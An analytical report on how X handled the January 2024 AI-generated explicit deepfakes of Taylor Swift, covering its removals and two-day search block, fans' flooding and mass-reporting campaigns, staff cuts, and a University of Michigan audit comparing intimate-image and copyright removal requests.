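# X's moderation response to the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, and the public reaction

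## What X did: removals, suspensions and a two-day block on searches

In late January 2024, fake, sexually explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift, made with artificial intelligence (AI), spread on X, formerly Twitter. One post drew tens of millions of views before X suspended the account behind it. X continued to remove posts and suspend accounts, then blocked ordinary searches for Swift's name for about two days. Meanwhile, Swift's fans fought the images on their own, critics blamed staff cuts at X, and the White House and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called for new laws.

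The Swift images were deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI so that they appear to show a real person. They were also non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or fake, that others make or share without that person's consent. X uses the term "non-consensual nudity" in its rules. A platform's trust and safety staff are the employees and contractors who write and enforce its rules on harmful content. The staff include content moderators, who review posts and decide whether they break the rules.

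Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He loosened its moderation policies and spent less on policing content, according to Today in the Markets' *X blocks Taylor Swift searches after fake AI videos go viral*.

### The rules already in force

X could act against the images under its existing *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021), which still applied in January 2024. The policy barred users from posting explicit images produced or distributed without the consent of the person in them. Its examples included pictures that digitally place a person's face on someone else's nude body. An image generated entirely by AI differs slightly because it doesn't use a second person's body, but X presented its list of examples as incomplete.

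X promised to suspend the original poster of such an image immediately and permanently. Other people who shared it, perhaps out of shock or to denounce it, had to delete the post and were temporarily locked out of their accounts. X suspended them permanently only if they did it again.

Two features of the policy made quick enforcement harder. X permits pornography if everyone in it has consented and the poster marks it as sensitive, so a moderator who sees a nude image must still determine whether the person consented. Also, anyone could report certain kinds of content, such as pictures taken up a person's skirt or posts offering money for intimate photos, but for other kinds, including face-swapped nudes, X warned that it might need to hear from the person depicted or a representative such as a lawyer. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) now explicitly covers AI-generated media, allows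 anyone to report a violation and treats reposts as violations too.

The other relevant rule, X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), fits the case less well. It covered posts that contained deceptively altered or fabricated media, or presented media deceptively, and that were also likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. The Swift images easily meet the second part of this test, because the policy counted harassment of a particular person as serious harm. Whether they were deceptive is less clear, because many users found them under the phrase "Taylor Swift AI", which labels them as artificial. News coverage often cited this policy, as Mashable's *X makes Taylor Swift's name unsearchable amid viral deep fakes* (2024) did, but X based its public statement on the nudity rule, which does not require deception.

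### From the viral post to X's statement

The images had circulated before they reached a mass audience. Ben Decker, of the threat intelligence group Memetica, traced one to 6 January, according to The New Daily's *X pauses some Swift searches as deepfake images spread*. The news site 404 Media saw the same images in a group on the messaging app Telegram a day before they spread widely on X.

The images went viral on X on Wednesday 24 January, according to NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X, evading moderation*. The most prominent post came from a verified account, meaning one with X's check mark. According to The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, other accounts copied the images as users discussed the post, and "Taylor Swift AI" then became a trending topic in some regions. Gizmodo reported that the phrase trended worldwide.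 The Verge's narrower claim is safer, because X's trend lists vary by location. By listing the phrase, X's software directed people who had never looked for the images to a search that would find them.

X suspended the account on Thursday 25 January, about 17 to 19 hours after the post went up, as its nudity rule prescribed for an original poster. The suspension removed one source but not the copies, because X must find and judge each re-uploaded picture as a separate post. Many copies were still up when The Verge published its report that day, and new fakes kept appearing. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, found at least a couple of dozen different AI-generated images, according to the Associated Press's *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024).

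X first responded publicly in a statement from its Safety account, which said that the company strictly prohibited non-consensual nudity and had a "zero-tolerance policy" towards it. X said its teams were "actively removing all identified images", acting against the accounts responsible and watching for further violations. The promise to remove "identified" images covered only those X had found. X gave no figure for posts removed or accounts suspended, either then or in its later statements about the search block, so outsiders could see that copies survived but not what share of the images X had removed.

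News reports disagree by a day about when this statement appeared. Snopes, a fact-checking site, and Engadget's *X confirms it blocked Taylor Swift searches to ‘prioritize safety’* dated it to Thursday 25 January. BBC's *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift after explicit AI images* gave Friday, and *Pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift emerged on social media*, from Australia's ABC News, gave "early on Friday morning". These reports are compatible if X published the statement overnight, since late Thursday evening in California, where X then had its headquarters, was already Friday in New York and London. On either date, the statement came after the suspension and more than a day after the images had begun to spread widely.

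### What the view counts mean

Three figures for the viral post circulated in the press, and writers have often repeated one of them without mentioning the others.

| Report | Views | Other counts | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | over 27 million | more than 260,000 likes | 19 hours |
| The Verge, in Platformer | more than 45 million | 24,000 reposts; hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks | about 17 hours |
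| The New York Times, in ABC News | 47 million | – | – |

The journalists may not all have been looking at the same post. The Verge called its example "one of the most prominent", which implies there were others, and NBC News wrote of images in the plural. If it was the same post, the numbers cannot all be final counts, because a post with 45 million views after 17 hours cannot have 27 million after 19. In that case, NBC News most likely noted the count while the post was still up and worked out the 19 hours later, when the account had gone. The 45 and 47 million figures are close enough that they could be readings taken a short time apart. Adrienne Hunter, writing later in the Daily Dot, gave 22 million, which might be an even earlier reading. Nobody outside X could check any of this afterwards, because the suspension removed the post and its view counter.

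All of these figures count views, not people. According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user views it anywhere on X. The poster's own views and repeat views count, so someone who looks at a post on a computer and then on a phone adds two. X's documentation for software developers defines the equivalent measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, which would include people who scrolled straight past. CBS News' *X blocks searches for "Taylor Swift" after explicit deepfakes go viral* mistakenly turned NBC's 27 million views into 27 million "viewers".

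The count also excludes views of the post embedded on other websites, and when a user uploads a saved copy, its views are counted separately. The 47 million figure overstates how many people saw that post, but it may well understate how often the images appeared on X as a whole. Nobody has published a total for all the copies.

### When the search block began and ended

By the weekend X had been deleting posts for two days, but the images were still easy to find. It then stopped returning results for searches on Swift's name. Users discovered the block before X said anything about it. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Swift content unsearchable on X after pornographic deepfakes go viral* described the error message as of the afternoon of Saturday 27 January, when the company had still not commented. CNN's *Searches for Taylor Swift on X come up empty* reported the same error that day and included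 a statement from the company. On Saturday night Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, confirmed the block to The Wall Street Journal.

The block began by Saturday afternoon, though the exact hour is unknown. Reporters were already seeing the error message that day, so several later articles, including one from CBS News and Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, wrongly date the start to Sunday. Popular Science also called it a two-day ban that ended on Monday, which fits a Saturday start much better.

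Rappler's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches* and the Los Angeles Times (2024) both report that the block ended on the evening of Monday 29 January, so it lasted a little over two days. Benarroch announced that search was working again and that X would "continue to be vigilant" and remove the images where it found them. On Tuesday 30 January, searches for Swift's name alone gave normal results, but "Taylor Swift AI" still gave none, according to Associated Press' *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024) and NBC News' *X restores Taylor Swift search function after sexually explicit deepfakes went viral*.

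### How the block worked

Users who searched for Swift's name saw the message "Something went wrong. Try reloading." Journalists soon found ways around the block by trying variations of the search.

| Search | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | error | CNN, Saturday; Associated Press, Monday |
| Taylor Swift AI; Taylor AI | error | Mashable, at the weekend |
| "Taylor Swift", in quotation marks | results | CNN, Saturday; Associated Press, Monday |
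| Taylor AND Swift | results | CNN, Saturday |
| Taylor Swift deepfake; Swift AI; Taylor AI Swift | results, including manipulated images | Mashable, at the weekend |
| Other words between "Taylor" and "Swift" | results, including false images | CBS News, during the block |

X did not explain in its statements how the block worked, but it seems to have refused only a short list of particular searches. If it had refused every search that contained Swift's name, "Taylor Swift deepfake" would have failed as well. A short list would also explain why searches for her name in quotation marks worked. Quotation marks limit a search to an exact phrase, so the quoted name is technically a different search, and a list containing only the plain version would let it through. The Verge found that slight misspellings worked too, in tests described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes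 could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024).

X may have tightened the block as the weekend went on. On Saturday, CNN could still see results for the plain name under the "List" tab and the "Media" tab, which gathers pictures and videos. In *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift after explicit AI fakes circulate*, written for the conservative site The Post Millennial, Jarryd Jaeger reported that from Sunday every tab was empty and X refused any search pairing "Taylor" or "Swift" with "AI". By Monday, "taylorswift" as one word also failed, according to The Independent's *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift over explicit AI images*. But putting the name in quotation marks still worked on Monday, so if X was extending its list of blocked searches, it never added the most obvious workaround.

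Even a search block without gaps would have left the posts on X. Users could still see the deepfakes on the profiles of accounts that had shared them, and those accounts' followers could still see them in their timelines and repost them. Direct links from Telegram or private messages also still worked. X has not published how many views came from search and how many from these other routes, so there is no way to calculate how much exposure a search block could have prevented. The block came too late to affect the most-viewed post, which had been gone for two days.

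The block could stop people who searched for the images, and by Saturday people had many more reasons to search. The story had been in the news since Thursday, and on Friday the White House press secretary had called the images "alarming". Someone who had just heard about them would probably have typed the singer's name, perhaps with "AI" after it, and got an error. Some of those people would have given up without trying quotation marks. Popular Science wrote that the flood of images slowed only after the block. It offered no counts from before and after, and by then X had spent days removing posts while fans reported the accounts that shared them. The claim may be true, but the block's contribution to any slowdown is unknown.

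### X's reason, and what the block cost

Benarroch called the block a temporary step, taken "with an abundance of caution" while X put safety first. He did not say what the company was being cautious about. Decker told reporters that limiting searches is the simplest option for a platform that does not know where all the copies are and cannot promise that it has removed them. On this account, the block was in effect an admission that X could not be sure of finding every copy. X could block searches without finding the images, as long as it knew what people were likely to type. The New Daily called the measure a likely stopgap, and X's decision to lift it after two days supports that description.

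The block also hid everything else about Swift, and it came at a bad time. On Sunday 28 January the Kansas City Chiefs, the American football team of her boyfriend Travis Kelce, played the Baltimore Ravens for a place in the Super Bowl. Luc Cohen reported for Reuters that day, in *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, that Swift was due to attend. When search came back, most of the results that NBC News saw were about her appearance at the game. During the block, Jaeger could not find even Swift's own account, which had 94.9 million followers, by searching for her name. The supportive posts that fans had written to crowd out the deepfakes also became harder to find. Some users thought the block was justified despite this, and one told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it was a welcome first step to safeguard her.

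The error message caused a further problem because it did not explain that X had blocked the search on purpose, or why. It read "Something went wrong", as if there had been a technical fault, and by Monday X had added "Don't fret — it's not your fault." On Monday an account run for supporters of President Joe Biden claimed that Musk was hiding a photograph of Swift with a plate of cookies that bore the words "Biden Harris 2020". A PolitiFact fact-check by Katelyn Ferral (2024), *No, X is not blocking users from searching for Taylor Swift*, rated the claim false, and Snopes reached the same conclusion. Benarroch had confirmed the block two days before the rumour appeared, when the deepfakes were the obvious cause. The way X lifted the block also suggests that the photograph was not the reason, since from Monday evening anyone could search for Swift's name and find it, while "Taylor Swift AI"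 stayed blocked.

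## How Swift's fans fought the images

While X was still removing copies of the deepfakes, Swift's fans, who call themselves Swifties, started two campaigns. They flooded the phrases that led to the deepfakes with harmless pictures and videos to make the deepfakes harder to find. They also organized mass reporting, in which many users coordinate to flag the same posts or accounts to the platform. Flooding did not require X's help, but reports had an effect only if X acted on them.

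### Flooding

"Taylor Swift AI" was already trending when fans began posting real photographs of Swift and footage of her concerts under it, according to SBS's *Explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift on social media*. Many added "Protect Taylor Swift" or the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift, and "Protect Taylor Swift" also began to trend on Thursday 25 January. Thomas Germain's Gizmodo article *Outraged fans fight back against Taylor Swift AI porn images* put the number of harmless images in the thousands.

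Capital FM's *Why Is Protect Taylor Swift Trending?* (2024) quoted a fan post, alongside concert footage, that read "Stop searching Taylor Swift AI pictures and watch this iconic performance." Because the post contained the words "Taylor Swift AI", it could appear in the results when someone searched for the deepfakes. A post that said only "Protect Taylor Swift" expressed support but did not help fill those results with other content.

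As an invented example, suppose a search on X matches 50 posts with deepfakes and 5,000 harmless posts from fans. If X listed them in random order, someone who scrolled through 100 results would see about one deepfake. Without the fans' posts, the same person would see all 50.

The "Latest" tab in X's search results puts new posts first, so a steady supply of concert clips pushes older deepfakes down the page, though any new deepfake still appears at the top. The "Top" tab favours posts that already have a lot of attention, and a clip with a few hundred likes could hardly displace a deepfake with hundreds of thousands. Flooding probably worked better after X suspended the account behind the viral post, since the remaining copies had fewer likes to keep them near the top.

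Flooding search results did not remove the images, and it worked only for the phrases that fans chose. NBC News' *Explicit, AI-generated Taylor Swift images continue to proliferate on X* reported that "T Swift" and "Taylor Swift nude" still led to explicit deepfakes after X had blocked the more obvious searches. Fans could have flooded those phrases too, but people looking for the images could still try others.

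The tactic also risked drawing attention to the images. A phrase trends partly because many people use it, so fans who posted concert clips under "Taylor Swift AI" buried the deepfakes in search but also helped keep the phrase on X's trending list. *Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce Vs. The Internet*, published by the company Blackbird AI, raises the possibility that the trending topics exposed more people to the images. Some fans saw this risk at the time. One fan's post, quoted in Mikael Thalen's *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*, asked others to report the images and not give them more attention.

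The fans may have prolonged the trend, though they did not start it. Any harm this did depended on what newcomers saw when they clicked on the phrase. The extra attention was fairly harmless if they found page after page of concert footage, but the fans had sent a deepfake new viewers if the "Top" tab still showed one first. X has not published the search data that could show which happened.

Fans had only about two days in which flooding the search results could make much difference, because X stopped returning results for "Taylor Swift AI" on Saturday.

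### Mass reporting

Matilda, a 21-year-old fan in London, described the reporting campaign in a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. She noticed the deepfakes on Thursday morning, when they "consumed" her feed, and soon joined a group chat of 80 users. Members shared posts that they thought broke X's rules so that the others could report them too. This saved each volunteer from searching for posts to report, which flooding was making harder, but it also meant that the volunteers kept looking at the images.

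Other fans publicly asked for help. In *Taylor Swift Fans Are Very Angry ‘Disgusting’ AI Images Of The Singer*, Douglas Charles quoted one who posted a screenshot of a suspended account and asked for the names of other accounts, "so we can send the brigade over to mass report".

Some of the most-shared posts that Matilda reported came down, but X told her that others did not break its rules. She called the process "hit and miss". Under X's nudity policy, the company might need to hear from the person depicted, or her representative, before acting on a face-swapped nude, which may explain some of the refusals. Eighty reports from fans might get a moderator's attention sooner than one, but they would not meet this condition if X applied it. Moderators may also have made mistakes, or automated systems may have rejected reports that nobody read.

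Newell and Riedl (2025), two researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, interviewed Swift fans in depth about their experiences of reporting, their worries about deepfakes, and whether platforms or users should be responsible for dealing with harm online. They conclude that fans acting together can influence how a platform is governed, and they suggest that reporting harmful posts could be a form of civic responsibility outside fandom too. Interviews can show why people joined in and how X answered them, but they are much weaker evidence of why X removed a particular post, because fans saw only the replies, not the decisions behind them. People willing to talk at length about the campaign may also have been among its keenest members.

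Celebrities do not seem to have led the discussion on X. A sample of 131 top posts about the deepfakes, classified by who wrote them and whom they blamed, included surprisingly few from well-known influencers. Ordinary users and accounts with small followings were much more prominent. This fits Matilda's description of small groups organising themselves, but the sample can't be used to study mass reporting, since reports are private. It is also a poor guide to flooding, because most posts in a campaign of thousands never become top posts.

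### Did the fans get the images taken down?

Many news organisations credited the fans. 23ABC's *'Protect Taylor Swift'* was headlined "Fans help get explicit AI fakes taken down" and described X's public statement as an apparent response to their campaign. The Guardian's *Inside the Taylor Swift deepfake scandal* (2024) reported that it was largely fans who had mobilised and mass-reported the images.

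Journalists stated the fans' claim more firmly as they repeated it. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported that "some of the singer's fans" said their campaigns had taken the images down. Several days later, NBC News stated as fact that fans had mass-reported the account behind the viral post and got it suspended. Its story included no confirmation from X, which had not replied to NBC's request for comment.

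That suspension is still the strongest evidence that the fans' campaign worked. It came on Thursday, before the White House commented on Friday and X blocked searches on Saturday, so neither can explain it. Thalen reported that fans had organised specifically to get the post removed. SBS also described X as relying heavily on automated systems and user reports, so many removals probably began when somebody flagged a post.

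But people other than fans could also have alerted X. The images had tens of millions of views, so users with no interest in Swift would have reported them too, and X's staff could see that the phrase was trending. Journalists working on the story that day may also have contacted the company before publishing. Such contact can be effective. The following Monday, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed nine posts after NBC News flagged explicit or suggestive deepfakes of Swift to the company.

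The viral post stayed up for 17 to 19 hours, and it is unclear how quickly X responded to fans' reports. Rachel Ulatowski, in The Mary Sue's *Swifties Take Action After Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn of Taylor Swift*, thought users had probably reported it thousands of times. If so, X ignored a great many reports before it acted. Alternatively, the organised campaign may have begun only in the last few hours, as Matilda's account suggests, and worked fairly quickly. X has not released the times at which it received the reports, which would distinguish between these possibilities.

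Germain also mentions an account with more than 480,000 followers that X banned after fans mass-reported it. He doesn't make clear whether this was the account behind the viral post. If it was a different one, the fans may have caused a second suspension, though again the only evidence is that it followed their reports.

It is even harder to tell whether the fans prompted X's public statement. The Washington Post reported that they flooded the site after X said it was removing the images, while 23ABC put the fans first. The fans probably did come first, because "Protect Taylor Swift" was trending on Thursday and X seems to have published its statement overnight. But X did not mention them. It credited its own teams with removing "all identified images" and did not say who had identified them.

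Neither the fans nor X got all the images taken down. Mason Allen of Reality Defender told the Associated Press, in a story CBS News published as *Taylor Swift deepfakes spread online, sparking outrage*, that the images had reached "millions and millions of users" before some of them came down. On the following Monday, NBC News could still find them with basic searches on X, Instagram and Facebook. Popular Science gives the fans less credit than they give themselves, saying that the spread on X slowed only after the search block, but its view is no better supported than theirs. The fans very probably helped X find some of the images sooner, but there is no good evidence that they stopped the spread.

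### Victims without a fan base

The fans had only partly succeeded, but a week after the images spread, *Utilizing the Online Crowd* (2024), from the US think tank New America, argued that other people could use the same methods. It credited the fans with tracing the images to their source, drowning them out and creating enough publicity to force X and Microsoft to act. (404 Media had linked the images to a Microsoft image generator.) New America wanted more investment in technology that would help crowds identify abusive images and get a faster response, especially on behalf of people with less power. It conceded that nobody could expect such a mobilisation in every case.

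The Australian news site Crikey objected that "the rest of us don't have stans [devoted fans] to protect us". Noelle Martin, an Australian researcher and activist, had discovered 11 years earlier that people were putting her face into pornographic images. She told The Guardian that women like her would not have millions of people helping to take the content down.

A private person would have trouble using this tactic, and not only because she has fewer supporters. If just a handful of posts showed her, a few dozen friends could bury them in search results. But the friends would first have to know about the images, and she may not want them to. They would also have to post her name repeatedly, which could make other people curious about it. Swift's name was already widely known, so her fans took much less of a risk by posting it.

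Reporting ought to suit private individuals better, since one valid report should be enough, but often it isn't. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victim-survivors about reporting non-consensual intimate images online and found the platforms' processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". The sample is small, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part, but in a test on X, none of the 25 reports that researchers filed under its nudity policy led to a removal within three weeks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) still describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and a burden on survivors.

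Fame alone does not ensure that platforms remove deepfakes. Xochitl Gomez, a 17-year-old actor in Marvel films, complained in January 2024 that X had left explicit deepfakes of her online. She told an interviewer that the material had nothing to do with her, "yet it's on here with my face", The Guardian reported. *What do you expect?*, a study of public interviews and statements by nine celebrities targeted by deepfakes, found that they too complained of a lack of accountability from platforms.

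Because X had refused to remove the deepfakes of Gomez, Ulatowski reasoned that it seemed to have removed those of Swift only because an enormous fan base had taken action. The comparison is useful because Gomez spoke only days before the Swift images spread. Gomez was also a minor, which should have given X more reason to act.

But Swift's case differed from Gomez's in more than the fan base. The Swift images had tens of millions of views and worldwide press coverage, and X could hardly have doubted that she had not consented. The comparison is good evidence that X responded to pressure, but it can't show how much of that pressure came from fans' reports and how much from the news. Crikey's objection stands either way, because most victims can count on neither. A platform that acts only under pressure, rather than on a single valid report, will keep failing them.

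New America praises the fans for "finding and identifying the source" of the images but does not say what they found. SBS credits 404 Media's journalists with tracing the images to a Telegram group. Searching for a website or a chat group is fairly safe, but a crowd searching for a person may accuse the wrong one. *Call the (Bot-)Police*, a study of Instagram users who hunt for fake accounts, found that these users acted as vigilantes and could harm others.

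Organised fans can also frighten people they have identified correctly. In the Reuters Institute's *Write a bad review of Taylor Swift and get death threats*, a South Korean music critic described emails and phone calls from angry strangers around the world, and messages to his wife. X can reject a mistaken report or restore the account, but a person whom fans have publicly accused by name has no comparable way to undo it.

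## Did staff cuts cause the failure?

Many journalists blamed Elon Musk for X's slow response because he had cut the staff who enforced its rules. The Verge wrote that X had "hollowed out its moderation capabilities", and The Washington Post said that it had dismantled much of its moderation soon after Musk took over. Emily Washburn quoted and disputed both passages in the Daily Citizen's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Should Inspire Outrage — But X isn’t to Blame*. Platformer argued that a site that allows pornography can separate it from abuse only with strong policies, dedicated teams and rapid enforcement, and that X had none of these.

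Nobody disputes that Musk cut staff, but it is less clear whether X would have removed the images sooner if he hadn't. That depends partly on which jobs he cut.

### The figures X gave to Australia's regulator

The most detailed staffing figures come from X. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a legal notice about online hate, asking for its staff numbers as of 27 October 2022, just before Musk's takeover, and 31 May 2023. eSafety published X's answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), which came out in the same month as the Swift images.

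| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Both kinds of moderator, added together | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |

*Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, a press release from the regulator eSafety, correctly said that X had more than halved the number of moderators it employed directly. But those employees made up about 4% of X's moderators. Contractors did nearly all the reviewing, and X kept most of them, so the total number of moderators fell by only 13%.

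The cuts to engineers were much deeper. If the overall total includes engineers and moderators, as its label suggests, the number of other trust and safety staff also fell by 59%, from 1,063 to 438. That group would include people who write the rules and investigate organised abuse. X had therefore kept most of the people who review posts but lost most of those who build their tools and write their rules. When a deepfake spreads within hours, moderators need software to move the urgent post to the front of the queue and to find copies of it.

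X also told eSafety that its median time to respond to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours before the takeover to 12 hours after it for public posts, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, pointed out that the delays coincided with the staff cuts. She called the combination of fewer staff and thousands of reinstated accounts "a bit of a perfect storm". At the time, her office was taking X to court over an earlier notice.

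A rise in reports may also have contributed to the delays. In figures that eSafety describes as covering Australia, X counted about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, or roughly 23% more per day. If reports rose as much worldwide, the extra work could account for much of a 20% slowdown on public posts, even if no staff had left.

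The viral Swift post stayed up for about 17 hours. Even if the cuts caused the whole slowdown in handling hate reports, and slowed the handling of nudity reports by the same amount, X would still have taken about 14 hours to remove the post without them, long enough for it to draw a huge number of views. This estimate is rough because the figures cover hate, not nudity, and end eight months before the incident. A median is also a poor guide to how X handles its most urgent cases.

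### Moderator numbers when the images spread

X's later reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law that requires large platforms to publish moderation data, partly fill the eight-month gap. Social Media Today has tracked the moderator headcounts in these reports. The headcounts appear to be worldwide totals, since X says these moderators do not work only on EU matters.

| Date | Moderators | Source |
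|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2,720 | eSafety |
| May 2023 | 2,356 | eSafety |
| November 2023 | 2,294 | Social Media Today |
| Spring 2024 | 1,849 | Social Media Today |
| Report for April to September 2024 | 1,275 | X |
| Report for the second half of 2025 | 1,059 | Social Media Today |

By the figures X gave the two regulators, it lost 445 moderators between November 2023 and spring 2024, more than the 364 it had lost in the seven months after the takeover. However, X may not have counted moderators the same way for both. *X urged to answer content moderation questions* (Kroet, 2024) put the reduction at 20% since October 2023 and reported that X now covered four fewer EU languages. In May 2024 the European Commission asked X for internal documents on the subject (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024).

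The Swift images spread during this second round of cuts. X has not published when these moderators left. It had about a third fewer moderators than before Musk's takeover if they had left by 24 January, or about 16% fewer if they left later. Both are larger than the 13% drop in the eSafety figures.

### What X and its defenders said

X announced a new moderation office a few days before a US Senate hearing on child safety on 31 January. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas*, Joe Benarroch said the company aimed to hire 100 full-time moderators in Austin, Texas. They would focus on child sexual exploitation but also help enforce other rules. X did not say when the office would open.

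*Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X* (Robison, 2024) traces the office to spring 2023, so it was not a response to the Swift images. At that point, the company planned to start with 75 in-house moderators and expand to 500 if they did well. By early February 2024, X seemed to have hired about a dozen. Even the full 100 would have replaced fewer than a quarter of the 445 moderators who left around that time.

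Washburn defended X on other grounds in the Daily Citizen, which the conservative Christian organisation Focus on the Family publishes. She argued that X's rules already banned such images and that X was as able as ever to find them, perhaps more so, because Musk relied more on algorithms. She is right about the rules. But she offered no figures on detection, and X's own data do not support that claim for this kind of image.

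X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) covers 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024, which includes the incident. X counted 8,940 removals for non-consensual nudity in that period. Software made 2,253 of these decisions and moderators made the rest. X's proactive checks had found the post and passed it to a moderator in only nine cases. Under X's separate rule on sensitive media, which covers content such as unlabelled pornography, proactive checks led to 31,561 of 153,158 removals, or about a fifth. The gap is probably due to software recognising a naked body far more easily than a lack of consent. X removed only two items under its policy on synthetic and manipulated media in the same period.

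Total enforcement figures are even less helpful. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that X suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, up from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022, and said this seemed to contradict the idea that Musk's X moderated lightly. Fortune (2024) took the increase as a sign that abuse on the site had grown. Both interpretations could be true, and neither total measures how quickly X acted.

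People with inside knowledge of X's safety work gave Robison a more convincing explanation. One said that the number of moderators mattered less, in some ways, than clear policies and the tools to apply them, and that X had dismantled both since late 2022. The same person complained that moderators cannot apply rules consistently "if they're constantly shifting". These sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but the loss of four-fifths of the engineers supports their claim about tools. The complaint about shifting policies fits the Swift case less well, because X had not changed its nudity rule since 2021.

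Better tools can make moderation faster. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of platforms' moderation under the DSA, found that automated decisions were associated with quicker enforcement than manual ones. Platforms probably automate the easiest decisions, though, so the same software might not speed up the hard ones. A former insider told Robison that an AI system could judge a post in about three seconds with 98% accuracy, while human moderators were at most 65% accurate. Even if those figures are right for ordinary posts, software can't determine from a nude picture of an unknown woman alone whether she agreed to its publication. The question was much easier with Swift because her face was famous and users were openly calling the images AI.

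### The Michigan audit

The 25 nudity reports that X left unanswered for three weeks were half of an experiment. Researchers led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan published it later in 2024, in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used two ways of asking X to remove the same fake nudes, which separates the effect of staffing from that of the law better than staff numbers can.

The researchers generated nude images of five fictional women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They set up ten new X accounts and posted all five images from each, making 50 posts. After 10 to 12 days, they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. About a week later, they sent copyright removal requests for the other 25 under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The nudity reports said "This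 is a photo of me" and the copyright requests said "I own the copyright to this photo". Both added that the sender did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately.

| | Nudity reports | Copyright notices |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within three weeks | 0 | 25 |
| Time from report to removal | – | about 13 to 25 hours; average 20 |
| What happened to the five accounts | no penalty and no message | temporary suspension and an email |
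| Average views per post | 9 | 7 |

X did not even contact the five accounts in the nudity group, although its policy called for suspending them. The reports in this group were written as if from the woman in the picture, so X's need to hear from the person depicted cannot explain the result, though it might explain X's response to some of the reports by Swift's fans.

A general shortage of staff can't explain the difference either, because much the same workforce dealt with the copyright reports in about a day and left the intimate-image reports untouched for three weeks. The DMCA offers an obvious reason. A platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its legal protection against copyright claims over what its users post, and risks having to pay damages. In 2024 no federal law created a similar risk for leaving up an intimate image. An understaffed company will tend to deal first with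 the reports that could cost it money, so staff cuts and legal incentives can worsen each other's effects.

The law may not be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of report differed in other ways. The copyright notices included a postal address, a signature and a formal legal statement, and the researchers found in a trial run that X would not act on a shorter version. X may also find copyright notices easier to process, since it can check that a form is complete without judging consent.

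Legal duties do not always make X act, either. Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored* used X's form for content illegal in the EU to report 125 posts that broke EU sanctions, including programmes from the Russian state broadcaster RT. X acted on almost none of them, although the DSA requires it to investigate such reports. A law may work best when a platform can be sued for damages for ignoring a single notice, as with copyright.

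The audit was small, and its 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions, because X took down all the copies showing the same invented woman within minutes of each other. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the result. If X had handled ten such batches and removed five without regard to the form used, the probability that all five would be the copyright batches is 1 in 252.

How far the result applies to other cases is less certain. The posts averaged eight views each and came from new accounts with few followers, so X was under no outside pressure to remove them. Real copyright notices also succeed less often than the researchers' did. X acted on 64% of real notices in the second half of 2024, according to its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. The audit is therefore a better guide to what a private person could expect than to how X would treat images of Taylor Swift.

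The copyright removals in the audit took an average of 20 hours after notice, slightly longer than the viral Swift post stayed up. So X handled Swift's case about as fast as legally backed requests. She probably couldn't have used a copyright notice herself, because the rights in a photograph normally belong to whoever took it and she had not made these images. She had publicity instead. The staff cuts probably lengthened the delay, and the loss of engineers probably did more damage than the loss of moderators. But there is no good evidence that Twitter in 2022 would have removed the post before it drew millions of views.

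In their trial runs, the researchers also found a weakness that more moderators alone would not fix. When they sent a copyright notice about one copy of a picture, X removed that copy but left identical ones online, even on the same account. Yet X says it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images to catch copies before anyone reports them. If X had used similar matching for the Swift images, it could have found many exact copies after judging each image once, although people can often get past such systems by editing an image.

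### Reporting intimate images since 2024

X removes a good deal of non-consensual nudity and still relies mainly on people to do it. X says that in the second half of 2024 it received 76,392 reports worldwide under its rule against such content and removed 143,813 posts. Moderators made 88% of those removals and all 51,449 related account suspensions. X gives no figures for how long the posts had been up or how many valid reports it rejected.

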